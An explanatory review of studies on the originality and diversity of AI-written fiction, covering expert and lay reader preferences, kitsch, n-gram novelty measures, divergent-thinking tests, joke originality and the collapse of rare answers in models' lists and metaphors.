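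In the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples. For the fine-tuned condition, the researchers bought the books of 30 of the authors, all living, and split them into short excerpts. GPT-4o described the content of each excerpt. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passage that the model would later recreate out of the training data.

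Judges saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content and picked the better written one. In a separate task, they picked the one closer in style to the author's original. The expert judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the lay judges were 131 college-educated people from Britain and the United States. Three experts and five lay judges considered each pair, and the majority decided.

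| Condition | Judges | Chose AI for quality | Chose AI for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted (150 pairs) | Experts | 17.3% | 28.0% |
| Prompted (150 pairs) | Lay judges | 56.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned (90 pairs) | Experts | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Fine-tuned (90 pairs) | Lay judges | 68.9% | 80.0% |

The experts strongly preferred human writing to the prompted models' work, but they chose the fine-tuned models' passages in 56 of 90 pairs. The lay judges also favored the fine-tuned models. They showed no clear preference when the models were only prompted, since a split of 84 out of 150 pairs could be due to chance. The abstract's claim that lay judges consistently preferred AI is therefore too strong.

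Training was not the only difference between the two conditions, because the prompted condition covered 50 authors and three models, while the fine-tuned condition covered 30 authors and one model. If living authors are easier for a model to imitate, or harder for a person, that could explain some of the rise from 17% to 62%, but probably not all of it. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and overly ornate phrases that had helped experts tell AI text from human text. It may also have removed the suspicion that a text was by an AI, and any bias that came with that suspicion. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

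*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title through a very similar comparison between models and MFA-trained writers, so it adds little independent support.

The result is about imitating a known author in a passage of about a page. The judges never saw a whole story, and the instructions specified what would happen in each passage. The writers were working in somebody else's style, which may not be what they do best. They also had 20 excerpts as a guide, while fine-tuning used 583 times as much text on average as prompting. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that turning a summary into good literary prose still requires many original choices of wording and rhythm. That argument is reasonable, but the task didn't require inventing a story or a style.

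The experiment also doesn't fully establish that the AI passages were original. The researchers checked whether they copied the original passage and found little overlap. But a model trained on an author's complete works could also reuse phrases from the author's other writing, which that check wouldn't catch.

### Why trained writers and general readers disagree

The judges in this experiment had to explain their choices, and lay judges and experts gave different kinds of reasons. Lay judges tended to reward passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in a passage in the style of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", though Wallace is known for very long sentences. The experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for lay judges, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view,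 what an image contributed to the theme, and whether the prose explained too much.

Experts and lay judges could react to the same feature in opposite ways. In one pair of passages, about an internet-addicted character called Kant, an expert praised the second because its odd, slangy narration let the character's voice come through. A lay judge found that passage hard to grasp and preferred the simple language of the first.

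Reading experience probably matters too. A phrase that seems fresh to someone who reads a few stories a year may be very familiar to someone who reads hundreds of student manuscripts. One expert in *Art or Artifice?* objected that a GPT-3.5 story had reality hit its heroine "like a tidal wave", which a casual reader might not mind. If models favor stock phrases and plots, the people who read the most fiction will tire of them soonest, even when judging one story at a time.

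General readers differ widely in their tastes. On writing quality, the lay judges' agreement with one another was only 0.07 to 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 among the experts. Reporting only the lay majority's view therefore leaves out a lot of disagreement. The experts' greater agreement may partly reflect their similar training, since almost all of them had studied in American MFA programs. Their agreement shows that they apply similar standards, but not that those standards are right for everybody.

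Experts can also slip into judging the way lay readers do. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases where they had chosen an AI passage over a colleague's. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another was "pretty horrified". Several lost confidence in their ability to recognize good writing.

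All the models in these expert comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so the prompted result in particular may not hold for the models available in December 2026.

### Is it kitsch?

Klinge and colleagues theorize that people can enjoy a model's stories and still find them hollow because the stories are kitsch, which has the outward features of art but aims for mass appeal. A common example of kitsch is an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet, which people buy because it reminds them of Paris. Its quality as a sculpture hardly matters to them.

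The criteria for kitsch come from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch depicts things that reliably trigger stock emotions, such as the innocence of children or the pain of lost love. It depicts them competently and conventionally, so that everyone recognizes the subject at once, and it adds little to what the audience already thinks or feels about that subject. Such a work can be pleasant, even beautiful, but it has little artistic value.

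They argue that a model's training almost inevitably leads to kitsch. Predicting the next word rewards common phrasing and themes. Preference tuning then rewards whatever people rate highly, which favors mass appeal. They add that a model has no inner life and so has nothing of its own to communicate.

To test whether readers notice this, the researchers took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a short premise, then wrote a new story from the premise alone. In one of the human stories, a man drinks on a park bench, and a scene near the end shows him drunk in a playground, screaming for a missing girl. In GPT-4o's version, a father clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion and a bottle of whiskey until "a flicker of resolve began to stir" and he decides to honor her memory by changing his life.

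In a pilot study, readers split almost evenly over which story in each pair was kitschier, and they meant very different things by the word. So in the main study, 101 people each picked one of four definitions before judging five pairs. They didn't know who had written the stories.

| Chosen meaning of "kitsch" | People | Judgments that the AI story was kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% |
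| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% |
| Badly written or in poor taste | 22 | 31.8% |
| Ironic, quirky or for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |

The top two definitions match the academic idea of kitsch, and people who chose them usually found GPT-4o's stories kitschier. Yet in 67% of all judgments, people enjoyed GPT-4o's story more, with no significant difference between the four groups. Among people who defined kitsch as easy reading, 80% enjoyed the AI story more when they had judged it kitschier, compared with 52% when they had judged the human story kitschier. They may have liked the AI stories because they were easy to read, or liking a story may have made it seem easy to read.

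This is good evidence that readers can enjoy a story more while also finding it more sentimental. It is weaker evidence about artistic worth, which nobody in the study rated. Sentimentality and easy reading count as signs of low artistic value only if one accepts Kulka's theory. People who took "kitsch" to mean bad writing mostly applied the word to the human stories, although these had won prizes.

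The premises given to GPT-4o may also have made its stories more sentimental. The premise for the story about the father specified "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss". The human author had conveyed those feelings through a bottle hidden in a jacket and other parents hurrying their children away. GPT-4o was given the emotions by name and had to invent the details.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's fine-tuning experiment is the best reply to the claim that training makes kitsch almost inevitable. Klinge and colleagues find it hard to imagine a training method that would fix the problem, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon gave the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o more training on literary books. Trained writers then preferred its prose to that of their peers. The researchers didn't ask whether the passages were kitsch, but the experts' explanations show that they disliked clichés and heavy-handed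 exposition. So the conventional prose of ordinary chatbots seems to depend on which texts a model learns from and how, rather than on next-word prediction itself.

A defender of the kitsch argument could answer that these models only borrowed styles that Han Kang or Philip Roth's living peers had already invented. In Kulka's theory, kitsch uses an artist's innovations once they are established. This answer is partly convincing, because nobody in the experiment asked a model to develop its own style. But it would apply equally to the human writers, who were imitating the same authors.

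The claim that a model has nothing to communicate is harder to test. If a story is kitsch because no one intended anything by it, the same words could be art when a person writes them and kitsch when a model does. Reader ratings can't settle whether that is the right way to value fiction. Il Foglio calls it an aesthetic prejudice to believe that a story is worth more because of the life and work behind it. But readers who care about that life and work aren't necessarily misjudging the prose. They may want to know what another person made of an experience, and a model's story doesn't give them that, even if they enjoy it.

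## How the originality of a single text is measured

Readers can judge whether a story seems fresh, but they can't know whether somebody has already written something like it. Some researchers have therefore compared texts with huge collections of existing writing, and others have given models psychological tests designed for people. Models appear less original than people in some studies and more original in others, and post-training seems to reduce originality in one study and increase it in another. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different things.

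### Counting new phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "walked to the sea" is a 4-gram. N-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that don't appear in a reference collection, called a corpus. Suppose the corpus contains only two sentences, "The old clock stopped" and "She walked to the sea", and the text to score is "The old clock walked to the sea". The text has six 2-grams, and only "clock walked" is missing from the corpus, so its 2-gram novelty is one in six, or 17%.

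| Length of run | Share of n-grams that are new | Share of words outside any copied run of at least this length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 43% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The same sentence can score 17% or 100%, depending on n. Rewording also changes the score. "The aged timepiece strolled toward the ocean" describes the same event, but all of its 2-grams are new. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) warns that a change of wording can raise n-gram scores without adding a new idea.

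Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) designed the Creativity Index in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* to show how much of a text could be pieced together from existing writing. The index is based on the last column of the table, which gives, for each length L, the share of words that don't belong to any run of L or more words found in the corpus. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of lengths. In the example, "The old clock" and "walked to the sea" cover the whole sentence, so the share is 0 at lengths 2 and 3. The column adds up to 1.43 out of a possible 4.

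Lu and colleagues scored extracts from novels, popular modern poems and famous speeches against a corpus of 900 million web documents, after removing pages that copied or quoted the extracts. Five models (GPT-3, ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and OLMo Instruct) wrote texts of the same kinds, each text starting from the first sentence of a human one. The human texts scored 66.2% higher on average. The gap was 31.1% for poems, 52.2% for novels and 115.3% for speeches.

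These results are from 2024 and cover models that were already aging. The human texts were mostly by professionals or historical figures, so the results don't show how models compare with ordinary writers. The index may favor old books. Classic literature scored 21.6% higher than young adult fiction. Lu and colleagues attribute this to richer language and more complex themes, but nineteenth-century phrasing is probably also less common on the web.

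The same study found that the index fell by 30.1% on average after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference tuning. That figure counts only exact matches. When the researchers also counted close paraphrases, the index fell by 8.9%. They suggest that the models learned a style of writing that people prefer. If so, most of the loss was in phrasing rather than content.

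The index is hard to apply to newer models, because much of their training data is missing from the corpus, and anything they copy from the missing data looks original. For GPT-4, Lu and colleagues replaced the web pages in the corpus with text written by three smaller models. People then scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. This shows that GPT-4 writes more like other models than people do, so the score is closer to a measure of cross-model overlap than of originality.

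### Combining originality with quality

Random words would get a nearly perfect Creativity Index. To address this, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, take the harmonic mean of the share of unseen n-grams and a quality score from GPT-4o. The harmonic mean is low if either one is low. A text with 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. When they raised the temperature of the base model OLMo-7B, the share of unseen n-grams kept rising, but past a certain point the combined score fell because the writing got worse.

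They also compared OLMo-7B with its post-trained version, using 250 prompts for each of three tasks: completing a simple children's story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with unlikely tools. Post-training improved quality, as expected, but it also increased the share of unseen n-grams.

| Task | Unseen 5-grams, base model | Unseen 5-grams, post-trained | Quality, base model | Quality, post-trained |
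|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 37.4% | 42.2% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Poetry | 41.3% | 70.5% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Tool use | 52.0% | 55.9% | 0.46 | 0.62 |

This increase in originality seems to contradict the decrease that Lu and colleagues found. Including quality in the measure can't explain the difference, because originality also rose when measured alone. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the choice of corpus explains it, since they searched the model's own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general collection of web text. That is plausible but untested. The tasks also differed. The largest increase was for single lines of poetry, while Lu and colleagues' models wrote several paragraphs of a novel. Only one pair of models showed the increase, compared with three families for the decrease, and neither result is about diversity, meaning how much texts differ from one another.

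Padmakumar and colleagues also conclude that text written by models is less novel than human writing. Their story task is poor evidence for this, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used as the standard of comparison.

### What expert writers find creative

Both measures assume that new phrasing is a sign of originality. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 26 professional writers. They mainly read 50 passages of fiction from *The New Yorker* and 50 passages that two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote from summaries of the originals. The writers made 8,618 judgments of short expressions within the passages. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and struck the writer as novel. The researchers then calculated how unusual each expression's wording was compared with the models' training data.

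An increase of one standard deviation in how unusual the wording was nearly doubled the odds that an expression was rated creative. But among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording, about 91% did not count as creative. The writers were strict judges who rated only about 7% of the expressions they were shown as novel, so any measure, not just n-gram novelty, would flag many expressions that they rejected.

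The measure also missed many expressions that the writers admired, since about a quarter of the creative expressions had less unusual wording than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing a narrator's emotional distance from his partner. Conversely, GPT-5's description of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" had very unusual wording but didn't make sense to the judges in context. In the two OLMo models' writing, but not in human writing, more unusual expressions were less likely to fit their context.

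A small follow-up included five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds of one of their expressions counting as creative were about half those for human writing. Ten passages are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference was statistically significant.

The Creativity Index did better in another of Saakyan and colleagues' tests, where it helped predict which of two passages expert writers would prefer. GPT-5's count of the novel expressions in each passage predicted this slightly better. One passage in each pair was written by a human and the other by a model, so the index may have worked partly by identifying the human passage, which experts tend to prefer.

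The Creativity Index failed on more recent stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories from Reddit and 100 written by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The correlation between the Creativity Index and readers' ratings of creativity was only 0.07. Readers also rated the two groups almost equally for originality, at 3.13 out of 5 for people's stories and 3.18 for models' stories. A model judge was no better a substitute for readers, since it gave every model-written story 5 out of 5 for originality.

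The low correlation shows that the index can't replace readers' opinions, and it is further evidence that the originality of a text's phrases is a poor guide to the originality of its ideas. It doesn't show that the index fails to measure originality, since readers don't know everything on the web either. They may think a story with an old plot is new, or find an original story merely odd.

A better test of a story's originality would compare what happens in it with what happens in other stories. *GENIE* (2026) attempts this by using questions about a story to identify features of its content, then measuring how unusual those features are within a stated population of texts. The score changes little when the story is paraphrased, but it does change when the features change. N-gram novelty takes much less computation over a large corpus, though, and researchers still use it, as in *Evaluating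 LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026).

### Tests of divergent thinking

Divergent thinking is psychologists' term for the ability to think of many different ideas in response to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task and part of the Torrance tests, test-takers list uses for an ordinary object. For a brick, *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives building a house as a typical answer and a paperweight as a more creative one. Scoring usually depends on human raters.

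The Divergent Association Task needs no raters. People name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A computer converts the first seven valid words into embeddings, finds the distance between the two words in each of the 21 pairs, and multiplies the average by 100. Most scores are between 50 and 100. A list such as "cat, dog, horse" scores low because the words have related meanings.

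Models do well on these tests. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) reported that GPT-4 outscored 151 people on both of them and on a third, in which people imagine the consequences of unlikely events. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the word task, using 500 lists from each model. GPT-4 beat the human average, and Gemini Pro roughly equaled it. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people.

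Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues interpret this as a lasting gap between models and the most creative people. But the comparison favors the people in the top half, because they were selected for their high scores on this same test. Some of them were lucky, while each model's average includes its bad lists. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model would have to beat about 79% of people to match the top half's average. GPT-4's average at a high temperature beat 72%. The researchers also didn't know the participants' occupations, so the top scorers weren't necessarily people who do creative work.

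A list can also score high even when the model repeats the same words in its other lists. In the same experiment, GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4%. Newer models also repeat words across lists. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* that GPT-5.4 had the best average score of 55 models and included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

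Schapiro and colleagues also found that models that did well on the word task tended to rank higher on three creative writing benchmarks, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.76, and general ability didn't fully explain this. But the benchmarks mostly reflect how much people or model judges like the writing, so they are evidence about quality. None of the tests in the study predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended requests would be.

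A high score also doesn't require creativity. A simple program that chooses words by their embedding distances scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and models 81.1. Models may have seen sample answers to older tests, such as the Alternative Uses Task, during training, so *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* recommends treating their advantage on these tests as an upper limit. Schapiro and colleagues note that even among people, scores on the Alternative Uses Task have a correlation of only about 0.2 with self-reported creative achievement.

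The word task leaves out most of what a writer does. The ten words don't have to suit a purpose, and nobody checks whether the list is new. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) adds a purpose by requiring all the words to relate to a cue such as "rock". Neither version tests whether a model can invent a plot or write a fresh sentence.

### Telling a new joke from a reworded one

Rewording is a particular problem with jokes, since a comedian can steal a joke without repeating any of its phrases. Amir's *Are AI-generated Jokes Truly Original?*, a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Computational Creativity, proposes comparing the "essence" of jokes rather than their wording. The idea comes from the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which divides a joke into six components. The essence consists of two of them, the clash between two incompatible ways of understanding the situation and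 the reasoning that appears to resolve it. The setting, target and wording can all change without making a new joke.

Amir's example is a line by comedian Mitch Hedberg: "I used to do drugs. I still do, but I used to, too." In Amir's rewrite, a husband used to scream as a little boy when anyone changed the channel during his cartoons. He still does, but he used to, too. The jokes have different topics and share few phrases, so the second would score as mostly new on n-gram novelty.

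In practice, Amir reduces a joke's essence to two topics and an association between them. When *The New Yorker* ran a caption contest for a drawing of a cross between a car and a wolf, 1,096 people, or 17% of entrants, made a joke about a "hybrid". A match with an existing joke therefore doesn't prove that a model copied it, though the joke still isn't original.

Amir estimates how many different jokes are possible. An adult knows about 14,000 nouns, which form roughly 98 million pairs. With ten associations per pair, that makes about a billion jokes, and counting all the nouns in a dictionary raises the total to 32 billion. Amir concludes that no training set could contain them all. The estimate generously assumes that any two nouns can make a joke, and a large supply of unwritten jokes doesn't mean that models will write them. The total also depends on how finely one classifies jokes. At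 its most abstract, the theory has three kinds of clash and twelve kinds of reasoning, which gives only 36 types, so hardly any joke would count as new.

One proposed test is to give models and people the same random pairs of nouns and ask for a joke about each pair. An existing joke is less likely to fit a random pair, and the joke must also depend on those particular nouns. When asked why the apple sat alone on the chair, xAI's Grok 3 replied, "Because it couldn't find its ripe match!", which would work for any fruit. Amir's own answer, "Because Newton was late that day", depends on the apple because it refers to the story of Newton watching one fall.

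However, a joke can depend on the nouns without being new. Newton is one of the first things many people associate with apples, so others have probably made similar jokes. Amir also expects jokes about random nouns to be less funny than jokes about subjects people care about, so the test might underrate both models and comedians. The paper reports no trial of the method and doesn't establish how often models' jokes are new in essence.

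## The missing long tail when models answer with lists

A word list can score high for originality even when the same words appear in many other lists, as with the model that used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Researchers measure this repetition by collecting many answers to one request and counting how often each appears. This is easiest with short answers, such as the names of cities or trees, because matches are easy to spot. Models usually give far fewer different answers to these requests than people do.

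### Measuring a tail

If a thousand people each name a good television series, a few famous series will get many votes and hundreds of others will get one or two. Those rare answers are the long tail, and together they can make up a large share of the total. In tail collapse, the rare answers nearly disappear, and a few popular ones make up almost all of a model's output.

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. It builds on the surprisal of a single answer, which is −log₂ p bits for an answer that makes up a share p of the total. An answer given half the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one given a quarter of the time has 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal of all the answers:

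H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times for a list of three influential people, which gives 30 answers. If all ten lists name the same three people, each name makes up a third of the answers, and the entropy is log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, the lowest possible unless a list repeats a name. If all 30 answers are different, the entropy is log₂(30), or about 4.91 bits, the highest possible.

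| Ten lists of three names | Different names | Entropy (bits) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same three names every time | 3 | 1.58 | 3 |
| The same two names plus a new third | 12 | 2.69 | 6.5 |
| A new name every time | 30 | 4.91 | 30 |

The effective number, 2 raised to the power of the entropy, is the number of equally common answers that would be just as varied. The middle row has 12 different names, but two of them make up two thirds of the answers, so the effective number is 6.5. A related measure, collision probability, is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match.

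The maximum entropy also rises with the number of answers, from 4.91 bits for 30 answers to 7.49 bits for 180, which is another reason to compare collections of the same size.

### An early comparison with people

Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem and colleagues (2024), in *Growing a Tail*, asked eight models to name three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. They asked each model each question ten times, between July 2023 and February 2024. They used six of the models (GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3, Claude Instant 1.1, J2-Mid, J2-Ultra and MPT-Chat) through an API, which let them set the temperature, initially to 0.3. They used GPT-4 and Gemini through the ordinary chat interface, which has no temperature setting. For a human baseline, one researcher posted the questions on X and asked people to answer without a language model or search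 engine. The team used the first ten replies to each question.

Most of the models kept naming Charles Darwin, Karl Marx and Abraham Lincoln. The six API models averaged 4.3 different names in 30 answers, while people gave 25 different names in 28 answers. The table shows the number of different answers, with the entropy in brackets.

| Who answered | Historical figures | Television series | Cities |
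|---|---|---|---|
| API models, temperature 0.3 | 4.3 (2.1) | 5.7 (2.6) | 5.2 (2.3) |
| API models, temperature 1 | 7.8 (2.5) | 11.0 (3.1) | 9.8 (2.9) |
| API models, temperature 0.3, diversity prompt | 6.7 (2.5) | 9.2 (2.9) | 7.0 (2.4) |
| API models, temperature 1, diversity prompt | 13.3 (3.4) | 17.5 (4.0) | 13.6 (3.4) |
| GPT-4 and Gemini | 5.0 (2.4) | 6.5 (2.4) | 5.5 (2.2) |
| People on X | 25 (4.6) | 25 (4.6) | 27 (4.7) |

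The human entropies are close to the maximum for 30 answers. Ten people per question were therefore too few to show how varied people's answers are, and a larger sample would probably have widened the gap between people and models. The calculation also includes an adjustment that slightly raises low entropies, which makes the models' answers look a little more varied than they are.

Raising the temperature to 1 nearly doubled the number of different answers. The diversity prompt in the table, which added "Answer from diverse perspectives" after the question, helped less. Combining the two worked best, but the models still gave only 50% to 70% as many different answers as people. Women's share of the historical figures rose from 17% to 30%, but the added variety was fairly conventional. Many of the new answers were well known, and almost all the television series were still American, Canadian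 or British.

Switching between models added little variety at the original settings. The 180 answers from the six API models contained 10 historical figures, compared with about 26 if no two models had named the same one. With the higher temperature and the diversity prompt, the pool grew to 37 historical figures, 66 television series and 41 cities. Shur-Ofry and colleagues are too generous in concluding that combining these measures brings models up to human diversity, because they compared 180 model answers with about 30 human ones. Even with that advantage, the pool had higher entropy than the human answers only for television series (5.1 bits against 4.6).

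The baseline temperature of 0.3 exaggerates the models' narrowness. At that setting, the fox in the children's story would appear 91% of the time instead of 60%. But temperature can't explain the whole gap between models and people, since the models were still far behind at a temperature of 1.

The human sample is a bigger weakness because it consisted of people who saw one academic's posts and chose to reply. They could probably see earlier replies, and some may have avoided repeating them. Three questions are also too few to establish a general pattern.

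A later study used more questions and a higher temperature. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, gave four models 100 requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", repeating each one 100 times at a temperature of 0.9 to get about 1,000 items per request. For the typical request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named only 16 different items, when the minimum is 10. Amazon's Nova Pro named the most, with 31. The study has no human baseline, and some requests have few valid answers, such as Shakespeare's plays, of which there are fewer than 40.

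### The One-Word Census

The strongest evidence comes from a much larger and more recent test, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), in which 105 models were given 96 requests such as "Name a tree" and told to reply in one word. Each model received each request eight times, always in a new conversation. The models came from more than twenty developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The requested temperature was 1, although many of the services seem to ignore that setting.

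When asked to "pick a word", the models answered "serendipity" in 372 of 816 cases, or 46%. The next most common answer, "apple", came up 44 times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "rose" 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Answers varied much more in some other categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23%.

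The one-word instruction doesn't seem to cause this. When Parikh removed it and took the first answer in each reply, that answer was still "oak" 95% of the time. Painters were an exception, since the one-word format favored Picasso while longer replies most often named Vincent van Gogh first.

Even when models avoided the most popular answer, they tended to give the same second choice. "Mustard" made up 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup". Asking for something unusual had a similar result. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain request, but durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers.

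Parikh also scored each model by the average surprisal of its answers, using the other models' answers to set the probabilities. Each additional bit means the model's answers are half as common among the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30. Some of Phi-4's rare answers were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, so a high score isn't always a good sign. Newer models weren't consistently more varied. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24 and GPT-3.5 scored 2.06, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 1.98, was well above most other recent Claude models.

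Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using the first answers from a 2004 psychology study in which American undergraduates listed members of each category. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Among the students, 31% named oak first when asked for a tree. About 14% named orange first when asked for a fruit, compared with only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

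The exceptions were occupations, where the difference was tiny, and countries. Two thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others. So people can vary less than models when they share a strong reason to give the same answer.

The comparison isn't exact. The students knew they would be listing many items, while the models gave only one. Wording also matters a lot. The models answered "diamond" 30% of the time when asked to "Name a gemstone" but 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone". Parikh allowed for this by repeating six categories with the psychologists' wording. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader population would probably have varied more. None of these problems seems large enough to explain a gap of 69% to 36%. But the comparison covers only everyday categories,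 and there is no human figure to compare with the 46% for "serendipity".

### One person or many?

Zhang and colleagues argue that one person will keep recommending the same car. By that reasoning, *Growing a Tail* should have compared each model with one person asked ten times, rather than with ten people.

Shur-Ofry and colleagues acknowledge that the two situations differ, but reply that asking a model ten times roughly imitates ten users asking it the same question, and that all ten will get much the same answer. This is a good reply if the concern is what people receive, but it doesn't show that a model is less imaginative than an individual person.

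Unlike a person who is asked repeatedly, a model in a new conversation doesn't remember its earlier answers, which greatly reduces their variety. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to name people in various professions, and separate requests often produced the same names. When the researchers kept prompting for 100 rounds, Gemini 3 produced 88 valid names on average. By their measure, separate requests revealed only about 3% of that diversity. Models can therefore often give rare answers but seldom do so by default. Some prompting methods try to elicit these answers, including verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers along with their probabilities.

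Another way to meet the objection is to treat each model as one respondent. Parikh did this for 14 categories, counting only each model's most frequent answer. On average, the most common answer made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. So the concentration doesn't come only from asking the same model repeatedly. The 105 models aren't independent of each other, since many come from the same developer, but that is also true of the models people use.

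Using different models may add little variety, even when the answers are longer. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) tested responses to short scenarios with no single right answer. Sixteen different models produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct formulations. One model run 16 times produced 1.43, though the method somewhat overstated the single model's variety.

### From lists to metaphors

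Writing a metaphor is creative work, unlike naming a tree, but metaphors can still be counted by what they compare their subject to, such as the river in "time is a river". In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They plotted embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw a large cluster around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

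A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in an embedding, so it can make a collection look simpler than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what time was compared to in 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original project. They found that 90.2% of the answers compared time to a river. The next most common comparisons were a thief (4.5%) and weaving (3.3%). The answers contained 144 different comparisons, but nearly half of these came from one model that repeatedly listed many metaphors in one answer.

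Schaeffer and colleagues present this as a correction, since the answers formed one dominant group and many small ones rather than two clusters. Jiang and colleagues have since softened their wording to "two visually prominent regions". But the correction strengthens the case for tail collapse. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own collection from 15 newer models, 617 answers each gave just one metaphor, and 85.1% of those compared time to a river. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, or about 0.9 bits of entropy. Time is an extreme case, however, as it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which included love, silence and food.

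Neither team knows how often people would choose the river. In an article about the study's best paper award at the NeurIPS conference, the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) guesses that ten people "might" produce ten unique metaphors.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compared models with people on metaphors about other topics. Dong and Yakura had native and non-native English speakers write creative metaphors. They then gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b a description of each writer, including age, education and first language, and asked for metaphors from that person's point of view. Because every real writer had a simulated counterpart, this partly answers the objection about whether a model should be compared with one person or many.

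All the simulated collections were less varied than the human ones. The most varied, from Claude, had about 75% of the diversity of the metaphors people wrote without AI. Raising the temperature increased diversity only up to a limit. GPT-4o mini exceeded that limit at a temperature of 2, but about one word in seven was then gibberish. Dong and Yakura measured diversity with embeddings, which can show that the models' metaphors were more alike overall, but not which comparisons were missing.

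Longer creative texts show a similar pattern. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on Harry Potter fan fiction, uses for ordinary objects, and lists of unrelated words. They split the human responses into two equal groups and measured how many in the first had a close match in the second. They then replaced the second group with the same number of model responses.

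| Share of human responses with a close match | Object uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among other people's responses | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Among a model's responses, temperature 1 | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Among a model's responses, temperature 0.3 | 21% | 22% | 40% |

The models did worst, relative to people, on the most unusual human responses, as expected from tail collapse. They more often missed fan fiction passages with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Adding more models brought smaller and smaller gains. However, all five models are small and old by December 2026 standards, and a close match between embeddings doesn't show exactly what two passages have in common.

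### What would count as tail collapse in a story or joke?

Agrawal and Goyal describe the narrowness of model-written stories and jokes as the same long-tail problem that they found in lists. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the lists alone. The inference needs four premises:

1. Models concentrate on fewer answers than people do when a short question has many good answers.
2. Writing a story or joke involves similar choices, such as a name, a setting, a subject or an ending.
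3. Models remain just as concentrated when they make these choices in the middle of a longer text.
4. The combinations of choices are narrow too, so that whole stories or jokes resemble each other.

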